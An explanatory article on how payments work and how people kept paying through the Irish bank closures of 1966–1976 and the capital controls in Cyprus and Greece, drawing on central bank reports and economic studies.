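# How societies keep paying each other when digital money fails suddenly

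## What has to work for a payment to go through?

For most people, digital money is the balance in a bank account, which they spend by card, phone or online transfer. It sometimes stops working because a strike shuts the banks, a government freezes accounts, the power fails or an attacker gets into the computers. People still need food and wages, so they turn to banknotes, credit, foreign currency or locally printed substitute notes. How well these work depends a good deal on which part of the payment system has stopped.

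### Cash and deposit money

The public holds two kinds of money, cash and bank deposits. Cash means banknotes and coins, which change hands without anyone updating a record. A deposit is a claim on a commercial bank, so if an account shows 500 euros, the bank owes its customer 500 euros. Banknotes are also IOUs, but they are issued by the central bank. Deposits made up 97% of the money the British public held at the end of 2013, according to *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England primer (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014).

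When somebody pays by debit card, the banking system lowers what it owes the customer and raises what it owes the shop. People treat these bank IOUs as equal to cash because they are confident they can exchange them for cash at any time.

Commercial banks pay each other with their own kind of money, called central bank reserves, which they hold as balances at the central bank.

### Thirty euros by card

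A customer in Madrid buys 30 euros' worth of groceries with a debit card. This is the typical case, since cards were used for 54% of all non-cash payments in the EU in 2023, or about 70 billion payments, according to the European Central Bank's *Report on card schemes and processors*.

The till works out the price and the terminal reads the card's chip. Both need power, and so do the scales. The terminal then sends a request over a fixed or mobile connection to the acquirer, which is the shop's bank or a payment firm doing the same job. The PSR's *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card?*, a diagram from Britain's payments regulator, shows the acquirer passing the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. The answer comes back to the shop through the acquirer.

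The card network is often foreign. International networks handled about 61% of card payments within the euro area in 2022, according to the ECB, and Spain is one of 13 euro countries with no national network. Companies called processors, chiefly Redsys and Cecabank in Spain, handle much of the messaging. So even a purchase involving two neighbouring Madrid banks can depend on several companies unfamiliar to both the customer and the shopkeeper.

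At the far end, the customer's bank authorises the payment by checking that the payer is genuine, that the account holds 30 euros and that the purchase does not look like fraud. Most Spanish shop payments need this authorisation live, according to *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025). Some chips can approve a payment offline if the bank has set them up for it. A live check requires a working connection all the way from the shop to the bank, and the bank's software must be running with a correct record of the balance.

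The customer can now leave with the groceries. The shop's bank has not received any money yet. It has a yes.

Clearing comes next. It adds up what the banks owe each other and nets the amounts. Suppose Bank A's customers spend 5 million euros in shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spend 4.9 million in shops that use Bank A. If every purchase is for 30 euros, clearing reduces 330,000 payments to a single debt of 100,000 euros, which A owes B. Settlement is the final transfer that discharges the debt, usually in reserves at the central bank. Spanish card payments settle the following day. The acquirer credits the shop on the day of the purchase or later, depending on their contract.

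A card payment takes seconds at the till but relies on about a day of credit between banks. This credit goes unnoticed because each bank expects the others to still be operating the next day.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand describes much the same sequence for electronic payments in general: instrument, instruction, authorisation, clearing, settlement. For a card payment, only the steps up to authorisation are urgent. Clearing and settlement can run a few hours late without the shopper noticing. All five steps can happen while the bank's branches are closed, but the bank still needs staff to run its systems and the legal right to pay.

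### By phone, and in cash

The customer could send the 30 euros by phone instead. Bizum, the Spanish service for this, runs on instant transfers. The payer typically enters the recipient's mobile number, and a directory matches it to a bank account.

*Useful information*, a page from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes how such a transfer settles on TIPS, the euro area central banks' platform for instant payments. The payer's bank runs its checks, blocks the 30 euros on the customer's account and timestamps the payment. TIPS then blocks the same sum on that bank's own TIPS account and sends the receiving bank a request to accept the payment. If the receiving bank accepts, TIPS settles the payment and notifies both banks, and the receiving bank can make the money available. If it refuses, TIPS releases the block. The rules allow ten seconds for all this, at any hour on any day.

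TIPS settles each payment individually and directly in central bank money, as the Bundesbank explains. It does not net payments against each other, so neither bank is left owing the other overnight. But the phone, its network, both banks and the platform between them must all work at the same time. TIPS does not queue payments, so a transfer fails immediately if the paying bank has too little in its TIPS account.

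A cash payment is complete when the customer hands over the notes. No bank has to authorise it, and there is nothing to clear or settle, because the notes are already central bank money. The shop needs some change and reasonable confidence that the notes are real.

A cash payment depends on other systems only for getting the notes into the customer's wallet beforehand. According to the Bundesbank's *The Cash Cycle*, a commercial bank that needs notes draws them from its account at the central bank, and a cash-in-transit company carries them in armoured vans from the nearest central bank branch. Customers withdraw the notes and spend them. The vans usually take the shops' surplus straight back to the central bank, which checks the notes, destroys the worn ones and stores the rest to be issued again. The Banque de France (2024) does its part of this work at 23 cash centres and six branches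 of a sister institution, and destroys about 12% of the notes it sorts.

Countries organise the loop differently. The ECB lists bank branches, transport companies, law and geography among the reasons, so cash may be easier to get in one country than in another with the same number of notes per head.

The last link is the cash machine, which makes cash much less independent of the network. Cremades and colleagues note that Spanish machines pay out only when they are online. A lost connection therefore stops people from withdrawing notes as well as from paying by card, and cash protects them only up to the amount already in their pockets, tills and drawers.

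### Five kinds of failure

Sorting payment failures by what people lose is more useful than sorting them by cause, because a strike and a government decree can look the same to a shopper at the checkout.

The simplest case is a closed bank whose books are in order. Authorisation requests go unanswered, so a 30-euro card payment for groceries fails, and so does a phone transfer. The customer can still pay with cash, or with a cheque or signed promise that the shop holds until the bank reopens. Customers know their balance on the day the bank closed, but each week they are less sure what they have left, because their own unprocessed cheques and promises accumulate. When Ireland's main banks shut for months in 1970, a significant share of businesses in every sector found it difficult to assess their true financial position, according to Krueger (2018) in *Money and Credit*.

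When a modern government orders a bank holiday, closing the banks to stop a run, it can shut the branches but keep the computers running. If it also imposes capital controls, which are legal limits on withdrawing money or sending it abroad, the result is a freeze in which cards still work, as in Greece in 2015. The 30-euro purchase goes through because it only moves a claim from the customer's account to the shop's, and no money leaves the country's banks. Problems arise when the customer wants more cash than the daily limit allows or the shop has to pay a supplier abroad. Customers can still see their exact balances, but they cannot be sure the bank will ever be able to pay them in full.

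A loss of power or networks causes an availability failure, in which people cannot use the payment systems but the records are intact. A card payment fails at the first message, while cash still works for people who have it and shops that can trade without a till. When the electricity and the connection return, the balances are unchanged. The term comes from computer security, and the ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) uses an international lexicon's definition of availability as being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorised entity". (The ESRB is the EU's board for risks to the financial system as a whole.) The Iberian blackout of 2025 is a clear example, since the Spanish systems that clear and settle payments kept running on backup power while many customers could not reach them. Bank closures are also availability failures if the banks' books are sound.

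An integrity failure is worse. Integrity means that the records of who owns what are accurate and complete. It fails when somebody alters or destroys those records, or when people stop trusting them. The 30-euro purchase may then fail because the operator has halted the system, or it may go through against a wrong balance, in which case every further purchase spreads the error.

Repair is also slower after a cyberattack. The operators of important clearing and settlement systems plan to resume critical work within two hours of a disruption. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), from two international standard-setting bodies, acknowledges that doing so after an attack would probably depend on the data being sound. In one of the toolkit's invented scenarios, an insider corrupts the programs that validate the day's settlement and hides the changes in the logs. The operator then cannot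 confirm that its records are accurate, and regulators want proof before they let it restart. Backups may not help, because ordinary replication can copy the corruption from the main database. IWG's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, by a working group on how financial infrastructures recover from attacks, singles out this problem.

The ESRB argues that a loss of confidence in the data could set off bank runs and make lenders stop lending, even if the data were undamaged. It reached this conclusion by working through historical and hypothetical scenarios, and no one has measured the effect. The reasoning is hard to fault, though, because a depositor who hears that the balances may be wrong has every motive to withdraw cash before finding out whether they are.

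Last, banknotes can run short while everything electronic works. The 30-euro card purchase still goes through and the records are intact, but people who have no card and employers who pay wages in notes are in trouble. If the shortage is severe, notes become worth more than deposits. With this cash premium, someone might give up 32 euros of deposit money to get 30 euros in notes.

One of these failures can lead to another. A blackout stops the cash machines, and a freeze makes people hoard cash. When banks close, notes also stop returning to them from the shops, so cash builds up with retailers and savers while, as Krueger points out, firms search for enough to pay wages.

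### Why credit depends on the records

A customer with no working card and no cash can still take home 30 euros of groceries if the shop lets them pay later. In most of these failures, such credit is the real alternative to paying immediately, and it depends on whether the shopkeeper can judge what the customer will be able to repay.

A seller who accepts an IOU has to trust both the customer and the people who owe the customer money. McLeay and colleagues observe that in a system of private IOUs, people who trust everyone they have lent to may still worry about the IOUs those borrowers hold from others. Krueger gives the example of a plumber whose employee accepts a pay cheque while the banks are shut. The plumber may be honest and busy, but more and more of his assets are customers' cheques, so the employee is relying on him to judge which of those cheques are good.

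Krueger puts the problem as an inequality. On the day that the banks reopen, a person can meet their obligations if

(1 − f) × R + D + C + O ≥ W

where R is the value of the cheques they have received, f the share of those that will bounce, D their deposits when the banks closed, C their cash, O the overdraft they can expect, and W the value of the cheques they have written.

In a made-up example, a shopkeeper holds 10,000 euros in customers' cheques and expects 5% to bounce, which leaves 9,500. The shop also has 3,000 euros in its account and 500 in the till, with no overdraft, for a total of 13,000. If the shopkeeper has written cheques for 12,000, the total covers them, and another customer can have groceries on credit.

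If the bank's records are in doubt, the shopkeeper can no longer count on the 3,000 euros. That leaves 10,000, which is already 2,000 short. The 5% also becomes unreliable, because it was a guess about customers' balances, and those are in doubt too. A sensible shopkeeper would then ask for cash. Doubt about the bank's solvency does similar but milder harm, since the bank may be able to pay only part of the 3,000.

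McLeay and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota that societies need money partly because they lack a record of all transactions. If there were a complete record and people honoured their debts, everyone could run a tab. Bank ledgers are the nearest thing to that record in most countries, so an attack that ruins them takes away both the deposit money and the best basis for the credit that might have replaced it.

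Even with sound records, however, credit cannot continue indefinitely. If the shopkeeper's deposits are certain but the closure lasts twice as long, the cheques on both sides double. The cheques received are now worth 19,000 after subtracting the bad ones. With the same 3,000 in the bank and 500 in the till, the shopkeeper has 22,500 but owes 24,000. The shortfall arises even though nobody has cheated and no records are missing, because the promises have grown while the deposits have stayed the same.

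## How did Ireland pay when its main banks closed for months?

Three times between 1966 and 1976, disputes between Ireland's main banks and their staff closed the branches for months, and people paid each other largely with promises like these. Everyone expected the banks to reopen and nobody doubted that they were solvent, so conditions for doing without banks were about as favourable as they could be. None of the research describes a collapse, but it is less positive than the accounts in newspapers and at least one economics textbook, which say the country got by perfectly well.

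### Three closures

The Associated Banks, a group of big clearing banks that included Bank of Ireland and Ulster Bank, closed at 3 p.m. on 5 May 1966 and reopened on 5 August. In *Banks and the Economy*, Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026) count 829 closed branches out of Ireland's 836. The other seven belonged to merchant and North American banks. The closure arose from a dispute mainly about the pay of junior staff, who made up 3,400 of the 7,800 employees. The banks said they could not operate without the junior staff and tried to lay off the rest.

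In the longest closure, the Associated Banks shut on 1 May 1970 and reopened to the public on 17 November. Krueger notes that they had already been working short hours for two months, and that they needed until February 1971 to process the backlog of cheques. At the time, they had 640 branches and about 60% of all bank deposits. The banks that stayed open held around 20%, but they had few branches, mostly in Dublin. The Post Office Savings Bank had counters everywhere but did not offer full current accounts.

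People usually call the bank closure a strike, but in February 1971 a deputy told the Irish parliament that it had been a lock-out, meaning that the employers had kept staff from working (Oireachtas, 1971). The deputy said it was the 20th time they had made the point.

The last closure ran from 28 June to 6 September 1976. Researchers have studied it least, which is unfortunate because by then the public knew the risks of accepting cheques.

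### How a cheque stood in for a bank

A cheque is a written order to the writer's bank to pay somebody. With the bank shut, no one could carry out the order, so the cheque became an IOU payable on an unknown date. In *Money in an Economy Without Banks* (1978), the economist Antoin Murphy observed that people wrote cheques against the uncleared cheques they held from others, or against their own opinion of their creditworthiness.

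People used cheques both to buy things and to get notes. The notes mattered because 90% of the manufacturers and builders in a Central Bank of Ireland survey normally paid most wages in cash. Factories had to pay wages every week, but few of their customers paid in notes. They could exchange cheques for notes at supermarkets, which took in plenty of cash and had nowhere to deposit it during the closure.

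Suppose a factory needs £1,000 in notes for wages every Friday. It gets them from a supermarket in exchange for a cheque. The workers spend their wages at the supermarket, which has the notes back in time for the next Friday. After ten weeks, the same £1,000 in notes has paid £10,000 in wages, and the supermarket has its notes and ten of the factory's cheques. It has presumably been writing cheques of its own to suppliers. Without the cheques, the notes would have stayed in the supermarket's tills, so Krueger treats cash and cheques as complements as well as substitutes.

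Such exchanges involved large sums. In June 1966 a single supermarket chain was swapping £60,000 a week with big employers, according to a newspaper report that Horgan and colleagues quote. Cinemas, dance halls and pubs did the same, partly from public spirit and partly because they feared robbery. In Rachel O'Dwyer's Irish Times column *‘Of course I remember the bank strikes,’ my mother says*, her mother recalls that O'Dwyer's father, who owned a pub in Kilkenny, started carrying a gun on his way home with the takings.

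Cash still ran short, though not at first. Customers had withdrawn an extra £10 million on the last day of banking in 1966, and for a few weeks companies worried more about theft than about paying wages. By early June the surplus had gone. Firms were hoarding notes, and some offered a supermarket chain 6% interest for quick cash, although a newspaper found no sign that any such deal was made. Coins did sell for more than their face value. People needed shillings for their gas meters, and a shilling, worth 12 pence, soon cost 15.

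The state transport company, CIE, had supplied firms with coin in 1966 but refused to in 1970, because guarding it around the clock and insuring it had cost too much, according to a report written three weeks into the 1970 closure and reprinted by The Irish Times as *Bank strike leaves firms paying price for cash shortage*. CIE took £140,000 a week in cash on the Dublin buses. It used part of this for its own wages and deposited the rest at the Central Bank, so those notes no longer reached other employers.

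### What else kept money moving

The public had warning before each closure. In 1966 the staff union gave two weeks' notice, and people queued for new cheque books as well as cash. By late June they had used up the cheque books and switched to home-made cheques, written on notepaper or billheads with a stamp attached to pay the duty. In 1970 short opening hours and the blocked clearing system made the risk of closure obvious, and customers ran down their accounts before the banks shut.

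About 40% of the businesses that the Central Bank interviewed opened accounts elsewhere before or during the 1970 closure. Deposits at the banks still open rose by 70%, or £100 million. They might have risen more, but these banks were unwilling to accept cheques drawn on the Associated Banks, so customers who had not moved their money in time no longer could. The open banks were also "taking a tough line" on new accounts, according to the Irish Times report. Large firms benefited most, while a small shop in the west had no such bank within reach.

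British notes also helped, because the Irish pound was fixed at one to one with sterling and Irish shops took both. Krueger cites an estimate that sterling in circulation grew from £5 million to about £40 million during the closures, equal to a quarter of the Irish currency. Tourists and exporters brought it in. Notes also left the country. Companies outside the state refused Irish cheques, so supermarkets sent cash to Northern Ireland to pay for their stock.

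Norman and Zimmerman write in *The cheque republic*, an article based on the Bank of England's archive, that the Central Bank of Ireland had no practical means of getting more notes into the economy. This seems slightly too strong, because it supplied the cash with which the government paid its own employees and pensioners, and it offered limited facilities to the banks that were open. But it had no way to get cash to a private employer, such as a factory in Cork that needed 300 pay packets.

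Personal acquaintance also helped people decide whose cheques to accept. Ireland had one pub for every 190 adults, according to Murphy's figure in the blog post *How Irish pubs helped cure a shortage of safe assets* (2013), and a publican who knew what his customers earned and drank could judge fairly well whether their cheques were good. John Dempsey, a publican near Dublin whom Norman and Zimmerman quote, dealt only with regulars. He held thousands of pounds' worth of cheques in 1970 and was not worried.

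Some lenders didn't know their borrowers. At Dunnes, a large chain store, teachers and factory cashiers came to the accounts department to change cheques for cash. An official there said they were "mostly strangers to us", so the store had to guess whether their cheques were good. Other shops stopped taking that risk. By mid-June 1966, a Dublin department store had as many cheques in its safes as it could afford and was restricting credit to its best customers. It normally sold furniture and carpets to strangers by holding back delivery until their cheques cleared, but it lost those sales because cheques were no longer clearing.

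### Did cheques circulate like banknotes?

In the legend, a family pays the grocer by cheque, the grocer hands the same cheque to the publican, and the publican spends it again. *Money in an economy without banks* (2017), a post on the economics blog Moneyness, describes the episode this way, with uncleared cheques circulating in place of cash and everyone issuing their own money.

Someone who receives a cheque can legally endorse it by signing the back and give it to somebody else. In the older trade in bills of exchange that the post describes, each signer also took on the debt, so a trader could accept a stranger's paper if they knew the last person to sign it.

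The Central Bank of Ireland concluded in its 1971 survey that the original recipients kept most cheques until the banks reopened and passed on relatively few. A worker with a pay cheque usually kept it and wrote personal cheques for the shopping. If that is right, the cheques were mostly a way of buying on credit.

Krueger thinks the Central Bank understated the role of cheques that people passed on. A small share of cheques can account for a large share of payments if each is used many times. If people passed on only 10 of every 100 cheques but used each of those 10 for nine payments, the 10 would account for 90 payments, as many as the other 90 cheques combined.

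The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of nine payments per cheque is hypothetical. If the 10 cheques made three payments each, their share of payments would drop to a quarter. Krueger's evidence that some cheques changed hands many times is anecdotal, and he says the true shares are unknown. He does show that the survey cannot rule out circulation, because it described where the cheques ended up, not how many payments each had made on the way.

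Cheques from well-known firms and institutions were the most likely to pass from person to person. Horgan and colleagues quote the Financial Times of May 1966 on cheques "passing happily from hand to hand", but by June traders were cutting back sharply. A limited number of good cheques probably served as money, while most of the rest were ordinary credit. Both were quite unlike the substitute notes that clubs and local governments have printed in other crises, which had a standard face value and an issuer known to everyone in town.

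### Three ways to run a shop without a bank

Krueger sets out the choice that each trader faced as three policies. A shop could accept only cash. It could accept cash and those cheques it expected to be able to pass on. Or it could accept everything, including cheques that it would have to keep until the banks reopened. His assessment of each comes to this:

| What the shop accepts | Lost sales | Risk of bad cheques | Build-up of cheques | Build-up of cash |
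|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | Substantial | None | None | Substantial |
| Cash and cheques it can pass on | Medium | Low | Limited | None |
| Everything | Small | Limited | Substantial | Limited or none |

Accepting only cash is probably prudent for a single shop over a single week, but a shop that did so through a long closure would lose customers who had no notes. It would also struggle to use the notes it took in, because many wholesalers did not want to be paid in cash. The shop would have to store banknotes while paying its suppliers by cheque, increasing both its debts and its risk of burglary. If it used the notes to cash the local factory's cheques, it would take on the credit risk it had refused at the till.

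The middle policy avoids most of this, but shops couldn't control how many good cheques they received, which depended on how much the government, big employers and similar payers spent in the neighbourhood. Many traders therefore accepted nearly every cheque from people they knew. This was sensible for a closure of a few weeks, and the Central Bank found few retailers worried about unpaid cheques.

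### Why time was the danger

A shop that accepts every cheque has to pass Krueger's solvency test on the day clearing resumes, and the test becomes harder to pass as cheques accumulate. Suppose a shop expects 5% of the cheques it has received to fail and has a cushion of £1,000 in deposits, cash and overdraft. If it has received £10,000 in cheques and written £10,200, it has a surplus of £300. If the closure lasts twice as long and both amounts double, it is £400 short.

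For every £10,000 of trade, this shop loses £700 of its cushion, £500 to bad cheques and £200 because it spends a little more than it takes. If the first £10,000 took three months, the cushion would run out after a little over four. The shop would therefore have survived the 1966 closure, which lasted about three months, but not the 1970 closure, which lasted six and a half.

A shop could try to protect itself by writing fewer cheques than it receives, but all shops cannot do this at once, because every cheque one person writes is received by another. Suppose a baker and a miller each write the other cheques for £100 a week, and both cut this to £90 to build up a reserve. Each now receives only £90, so neither gains a reserve, and their trade has fallen by a tenth. If they try again, it will fall further. Krueger argues that trade in a country without clearing would eventually shrink in this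 way, as fear of unpaid cheques made people buy less from one another.

Ireland never reached that point, so this remains a prediction, but there were signs of strain. About 60% of the retailers surveyed were either unsure to what extent they would have kept accepting cheques had the closure continued much longer, or would have done so only for a limited time. Manufacturers were finding it harder to get credit from foreign suppliers. What people said afterwards about a hypothetical seventh or eighth month is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic.

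Norman and Zimmerman give an estimate of ten million uncleared cheques by November 1970, worth more than £3,000 million. Krueger's figure, from the Central Bank, works out at £5,000 million, almost three times a year's national output. The sources do not explain the difference. Even the lower figure implies an average of about £300 a cheque, while the schoolteacher at Dunnes was cashing a monthly salary of £45. Most of the value must therefore have been business debt, and the family cheques to grocers that are central to the legend were a small part of it.

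When the banks sorted through the backlog of cheques, most firms found that they had more bad debts than usual, and for a substantial number the problem was serious. There were also an unusual number of bankruptcies. In February 1971, the press reported that police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times the normal load, though most involved small sums.

During the closure, many customers in effect granted themselves loans by writing cheques they could not cover, and the banks approved the loans afterwards. The Central Bank thought they had little choice, since refusing would have disrupted the economy. The Associated Banks' lending to the private sector rose by about a fifth between February 1970 and April 1971, from £455.6 million to £550.1 million. The overdrafts were larger than a cautious shopkeeper could have counted on when accepting cheques. The informal system depended on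 this lending, and the outcome could have been much worse if the banks had been in financial trouble and unable to provide it.

People remembered the losses, and by 1976, O'Dwyer writes, many businesses had signs in the window refusing cheques. Norman and Zimmerman record a publican's banner that read "When the banks start serving booze, we will start cashing cheques".

### What it cost in 1970

Murphy's study is usually cited for the view that the closures did little harm. He compared monthly retail sales with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. Later writers describe his result very differently. Norman and Zimmerman say that he found no evidence of damage to retail sales in 1970, while Horgan and colleagues say that sales dropped significantly below his estimate during the strikes. Krueger reports significant falls in two of seven months in 1970.

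The count probably explains the disagreement, since one can emphasise either the two months with a significant fall in sales or the five without one. But it does not show that the closure had no effect. Monthly sales vary for many reasons, so a modest fall can easily be statistically insignificant, and sales may still have been slightly low in all five months.

Retail sales are also a narrow measure. Norman and Zimmerman point out that they exclude importers and exporters, who were in difficulty from the start and needed a government scheme to pay for essential imports, though fewer than one in ten of the manufacturers surveyed had to cut imports because of payment problems. They also exclude the labour spent on making payments, a job to which some 60% of firms diverted staff. One building contractor said he had ten employees instead of 30 because the closure forced him to spend Wednesday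 to Friday of every week scraping together their wages.

The closures hurt investment more than shopping. Nearly 20% of the manufacturers surveyed cut back or postponed capital projects, and a similar share of retailers cancelled or delayed theirs. Non-government business on the Dublin stock exchange fell by perhaps a third.

Some of these deals failed because they required documents that were intact but locked in the banks, and goodwill in the pub could not replace them. Property sales stalled without the deeds. Bank of Ireland's vaults also held registers showing who owned certain British government bonds, and without them London could not be certain whom to pay. One bondholder, who relied on the dividends, wrote to the British Treasury in August 1970 that he faced a summons for unpaid property tax.

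Nobody knows how much the bank closure reduced national output in 1970. A long cement strike was holding back construction at the same time, and the Irish Times suggested that it may even have eased the cash shortage. When a deputy asked that October what the bank dispute was costing trade and commerce, the government replied that nobody could separate its effects from everything else affecting the economy (Oireachtas, *Bank Dispute*, 1970).

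### What it cost in 1966

Horgan and colleagues have made the most serious attempt at such a separation, for the shorter closure of 1966. Irish gross national product (GNP), the income of the country's residents, grew by an average of 4% a year from 1961 to 1965, by 0.8% in 1966, and by at least 5.2% in each remaining year of the decade.

The economy might have had a bad year even without the closure, so researchers looked for forecasts made before it. They found a confidential projection of 3.5% growth, dated December 1965, in the archives of the Economic Research Institute. The Department of Finance had published a forecast of 3.8% in early 1966. Growth fell about three percentage points short of these forecasts. The shortfall was largest for investment, since both forecasters expected spending on buildings and equipment to grow by at least 5% and it shrank by 3%.

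According to the monthly figures, most of the trouble came at the beginning of the closure. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in May and stayed below its April level throughout the closure. Unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points to 4.1%. Retail sales fell by 0.2% in May and 1.3% in June, then recovered in July while the banks were still shut, which is consistent with people learning to cope. New vehicle registrations kept rising, and buyers could finance these purchases through hire-purchase companies, which had stayed open. Sales of other durable goods fell more than sales of food and drink but rose well above their April level once the banks reopened, so households had only postponed many of these purchases.

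Farm sales fell by 8% between the first and third quarters and farm profits fell by 26%, although prices rose. Newspapers reported cattle markets with no sales for lack of cash and credit. Many markets stopped until August.

The study then compares how 45 industries did in the second quarter. Output fell further where firms spent more on materials and fuel. Production was about 2.3% lower for every extra ten percentage points of output spent on these inputs. Output fell less in industries with larger stocks. Both results are what one would expect if firms could not borrow to buy supplies and had to use what they already had.

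Industries that paid more of their staff weekly wages instead of salaries also did worse, as did those that had been investing heavily. These results are harder to interpret, because firms with hourly workers tend to cut production in any slump and the paper offers competing explanations for the investment result. It states that its analysis reveals patterns and does not establish causes.

The forecasts also have a weakness, because the Department of Finance assumed that industrial unrest would not cause widespread disruption in 1966, which turned out to be the worst year for strikes since 1937. The study estimates that the bank dispute accounted for 37% to 45% of the working days lost, so more than half were lost to other disputes. A British seamen's strike also began on 16 May and lasted 47 days. The study argues that this strike is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, since exports beat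 the forecasts. That is a good argument about the seamen's strike, but it does not address the long strike in the paper industry or the other domestic disputes. Strikes explain only about a fifth of the differences between industries in that quarter, however, which somewhat supports the study's case.

The timing of the loss is also puzzling. A shortfall of three points over a year equals about 12% of a single quarter's output, yet total output fell by only 0.7% in the second quarter and rebounded in the third. Either the loss persisted long after the banks reopened, or something besides the closure was reducing output that year. One of the study's statistical exercises supports the first explanation. In that exercise, the economy was 0.6% above trend just before the closure and 3.2% below it in the second quarter, and it still had not recovered the lost ground six quarters after the banks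 reopened. A lasting effect is believable because the banks became more cautious, holding more cash and lending a smaller share of their assets.

*Banks and the Economy* (Lennard, Kenny and Horgan, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, estimated that Ireland was as much as 6.1% poorer than it would have been without the strike. It used a method called synthetic control, which here meant comparing Ireland with a weighted average of other economies. But the comparison started at the end of 1964, when rumours of a strike had set off a brief run on the banks. It would therefore have counted anything peculiar to Ireland over the next year and a half as an effect of the strike, including the credit restrictions that began in early 1965. The 2026 revision drops the estimate and says only that the closure "was associated with a shortfall in economic activity".

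## What happens when accounts are frozen but cards still work?

Hardly anyone in Ireland feared that the banks would fail, but many depositors did in Cyprus in March 2013 and in Greece in June 2015. Both governments closed the banks before customers could empty them. Cards and cash machines kept working in both countries. Greeks used their cards far more than before, while many shops in Cyprus refused cards.

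### Two closures

Cyprus's banks closed with little warning. On Friday 15 March 2013, euro area finance ministers met to settle the terms of a rescue, while the European Central Bank threatened to withdraw the emergency loans that Cypriot banks depended on. "Basically, they were telling us, 'Your banks would have to close,'" Michalis Sarris, then finance minister, recalls in *Crisis in Cyprus*, a history by the euro area's rescue fund, the ESM. The next day Cypriots learned of a proposed levy on savings, which would have taxed even insured deposits (Michaelides, 2014, *What happened in Cyprus*). Parliament rejected the levy on the Tuesday, but the banks, shut since the weekend, did not reopen until 28 March. Under the final deal, uninsured depositors had to help pay for the rescue.

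Greeks had months to prepare. They withdrew 48.6 billion euros, more than a quarter of all deposits, in the first half of 2015, according to *Guaranteeing Trade in a Severe Crisis* (Kotidis, MacDonald and Malliaropulos, 2023). When the government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the central banks stopped increasing their emergency lending. The government closed the banks on 28 June, initially until 6 July, but they did not reopen until 20 July.

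The main rules come from the Central Bank of Cyprus' *Cyprus Restrictive Measures on Transactions* (2013) and a client note by the law firm Reed Smith (2015).

| | Cyprus, on reopening | Greece, during the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | €300 a day per person at each bank | €60 a day per card |
| Domestic card payments | Allowed | Allowed |
| Domestic transfers | To another bank only for business payments, wages and a few other purposes | Allowed online and by phone |
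| Payments abroad | Business payments above €5,000 a day needed approval | Needed approval |

Cypriots could save up any unused cash allowance, but they could not cash cheques. A committee at the central bank approved business payments of 5,001 to 200,000 euros in daily batches and considered larger ones individually. It had to consider how much ready money the paying bank had left, so whether an importer could pay for an order could depend on its bank's funds as well as its own balance.

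Cyprus relaxed the rules on transfers long before the rules on cash. By 25 April, the Cyprus Ministry of Finance's *The Enforcement of Restrictive Measures on Transactions in case of Emergency Law* (2013) allowed domestic purchases of up to 300,000 euros by transfer, usually without paperwork, and expressly exempted card payments. The twenty-fifth decree (2014), issued the following January, still included the 300-euro cash limit.

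Greece also eased its limits on cash withdrawals slowly. *Digital payments after capital controls* (2018), by the Greek economic research foundation IOBE, sets out the steps. From 18 July 2015, Greeks could withdraw their 60 euros a day as a weekly sum of 420 euros, so they no longer had to queue every day. The limit rose to 1,800 euros a month in September 2017 and 5,000 in May 2018.

### How trapped money keeps moving

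Suppose a Greek customer buys 30 euros of groceries by card. The supermarket uses the money to pay wages by transfer, a worker uses it to pay an electricity bill, and the electricity company uses it to pay tax. The same 30 euros have covered four payments without leaving the country or being withdrawn as cash.

When a payment goes from one bank to another, the paying bank must also hand over central bank reserves, and a weak bank may not have enough. That is probably why Cyprus at first restricted transfers even between its own banks. Customers of Laiki, the troubled second-largest bank, could otherwise have drained it by moving their savings to a stronger bank, without withdrawing any cash. The April decree still let a person move only 10,000 euros a month from each bank to another, unless the transfer paid for goods or services.

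Euros trapped in a bank account are less useful than banknotes, so they should be worth less. The World Economic Forum's *How Greece became a dual-currency economy* (2016), an essay first published by Project Syndicate, argues that capital controls split a currency in two. The rules themselves treated new money differently from trapped deposits. Cyprus exempted money newly arrived from abroad, and Greece let people withdraw without limit any cash they deposited after 22 July 2016. Koutras, a financial trainer writing on an LSE blog, reports a black market in which cash euros cost 5–7% more than euros in the bank. Koutras gives no source for the premium and doesn't say how much money was exchanged at that price, so the report is better evidence that such a market existed than of what most people paid.

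A shop has a further reason to prefer notes if it expects depositors to lose money. Suppose a grocer makes three cents of profit on each euro of sales and sees a one-in-three chance of a 10% levy on deposits. The expected loss on a euro left in the bank is 3.3 cents, which is more than the profit. But the grocer loses only if the money is still in the account when the levy comes, so accepting cards carries little risk if a wholesaler will take a transfer the same evening. The wholesaler will want to pass the money on too, and can do so as long as it has wages, taxes or loan instalments to pay from a bank account.

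### Did Cypriot shops refuse cards?

Many businesses in Cyprus insisted on cash during the 2013 banking crisis. AFP's *As shop-keepers demand cash & buyers run out of it, banks refuse* (2013) describes petrol stations, cafes, restaurants and kiosks doing so, though some larger stores still took cards. A restaurant manager in Nicosia said he had to ask his customers for cash because his suppliers wanted only cash. His business had fallen by 70% in three days.

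Officially, there was no reason to refuse cards. The UK Government's *Cyprus banks*, a notice for travellers, said that cards and cash machines could be used as normal. After complaints about petrol stations, the head of their association said that 260 of the country's 280 stations were accepting credit cards, according to AP's *Bank closure leaves Cyprus businesses high and dry*. He had an interest in calming drivers, but such a specific claim would have been easy to disprove. It is also consistent with the reports of refusals, since the other 20 stations could have turned away many drivers.

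An attendant at one station turned away two motorists while a Reuters reporter was there, according to a report carried by Voice of America. "How will I know if there's money in the account?" he asked. He could have checked with the card terminal, because the authorisation system did not need open branches, but he still would not have known when the station could use the money.

Card spending fell less than these stories suggest. CyprusProfile's *Credit card spending up 18%* (2014), using figures from the card clearing company JCC, reports that Cypriots spent 167 million euros by card at home in March 2014, 18% more than a year earlier. The March 2013 total was therefore about 142 million. If March 2014 was a normal month and the whole 25 million shortfall came during the 12-day closure, card spending on those days was still about 60% of normal.

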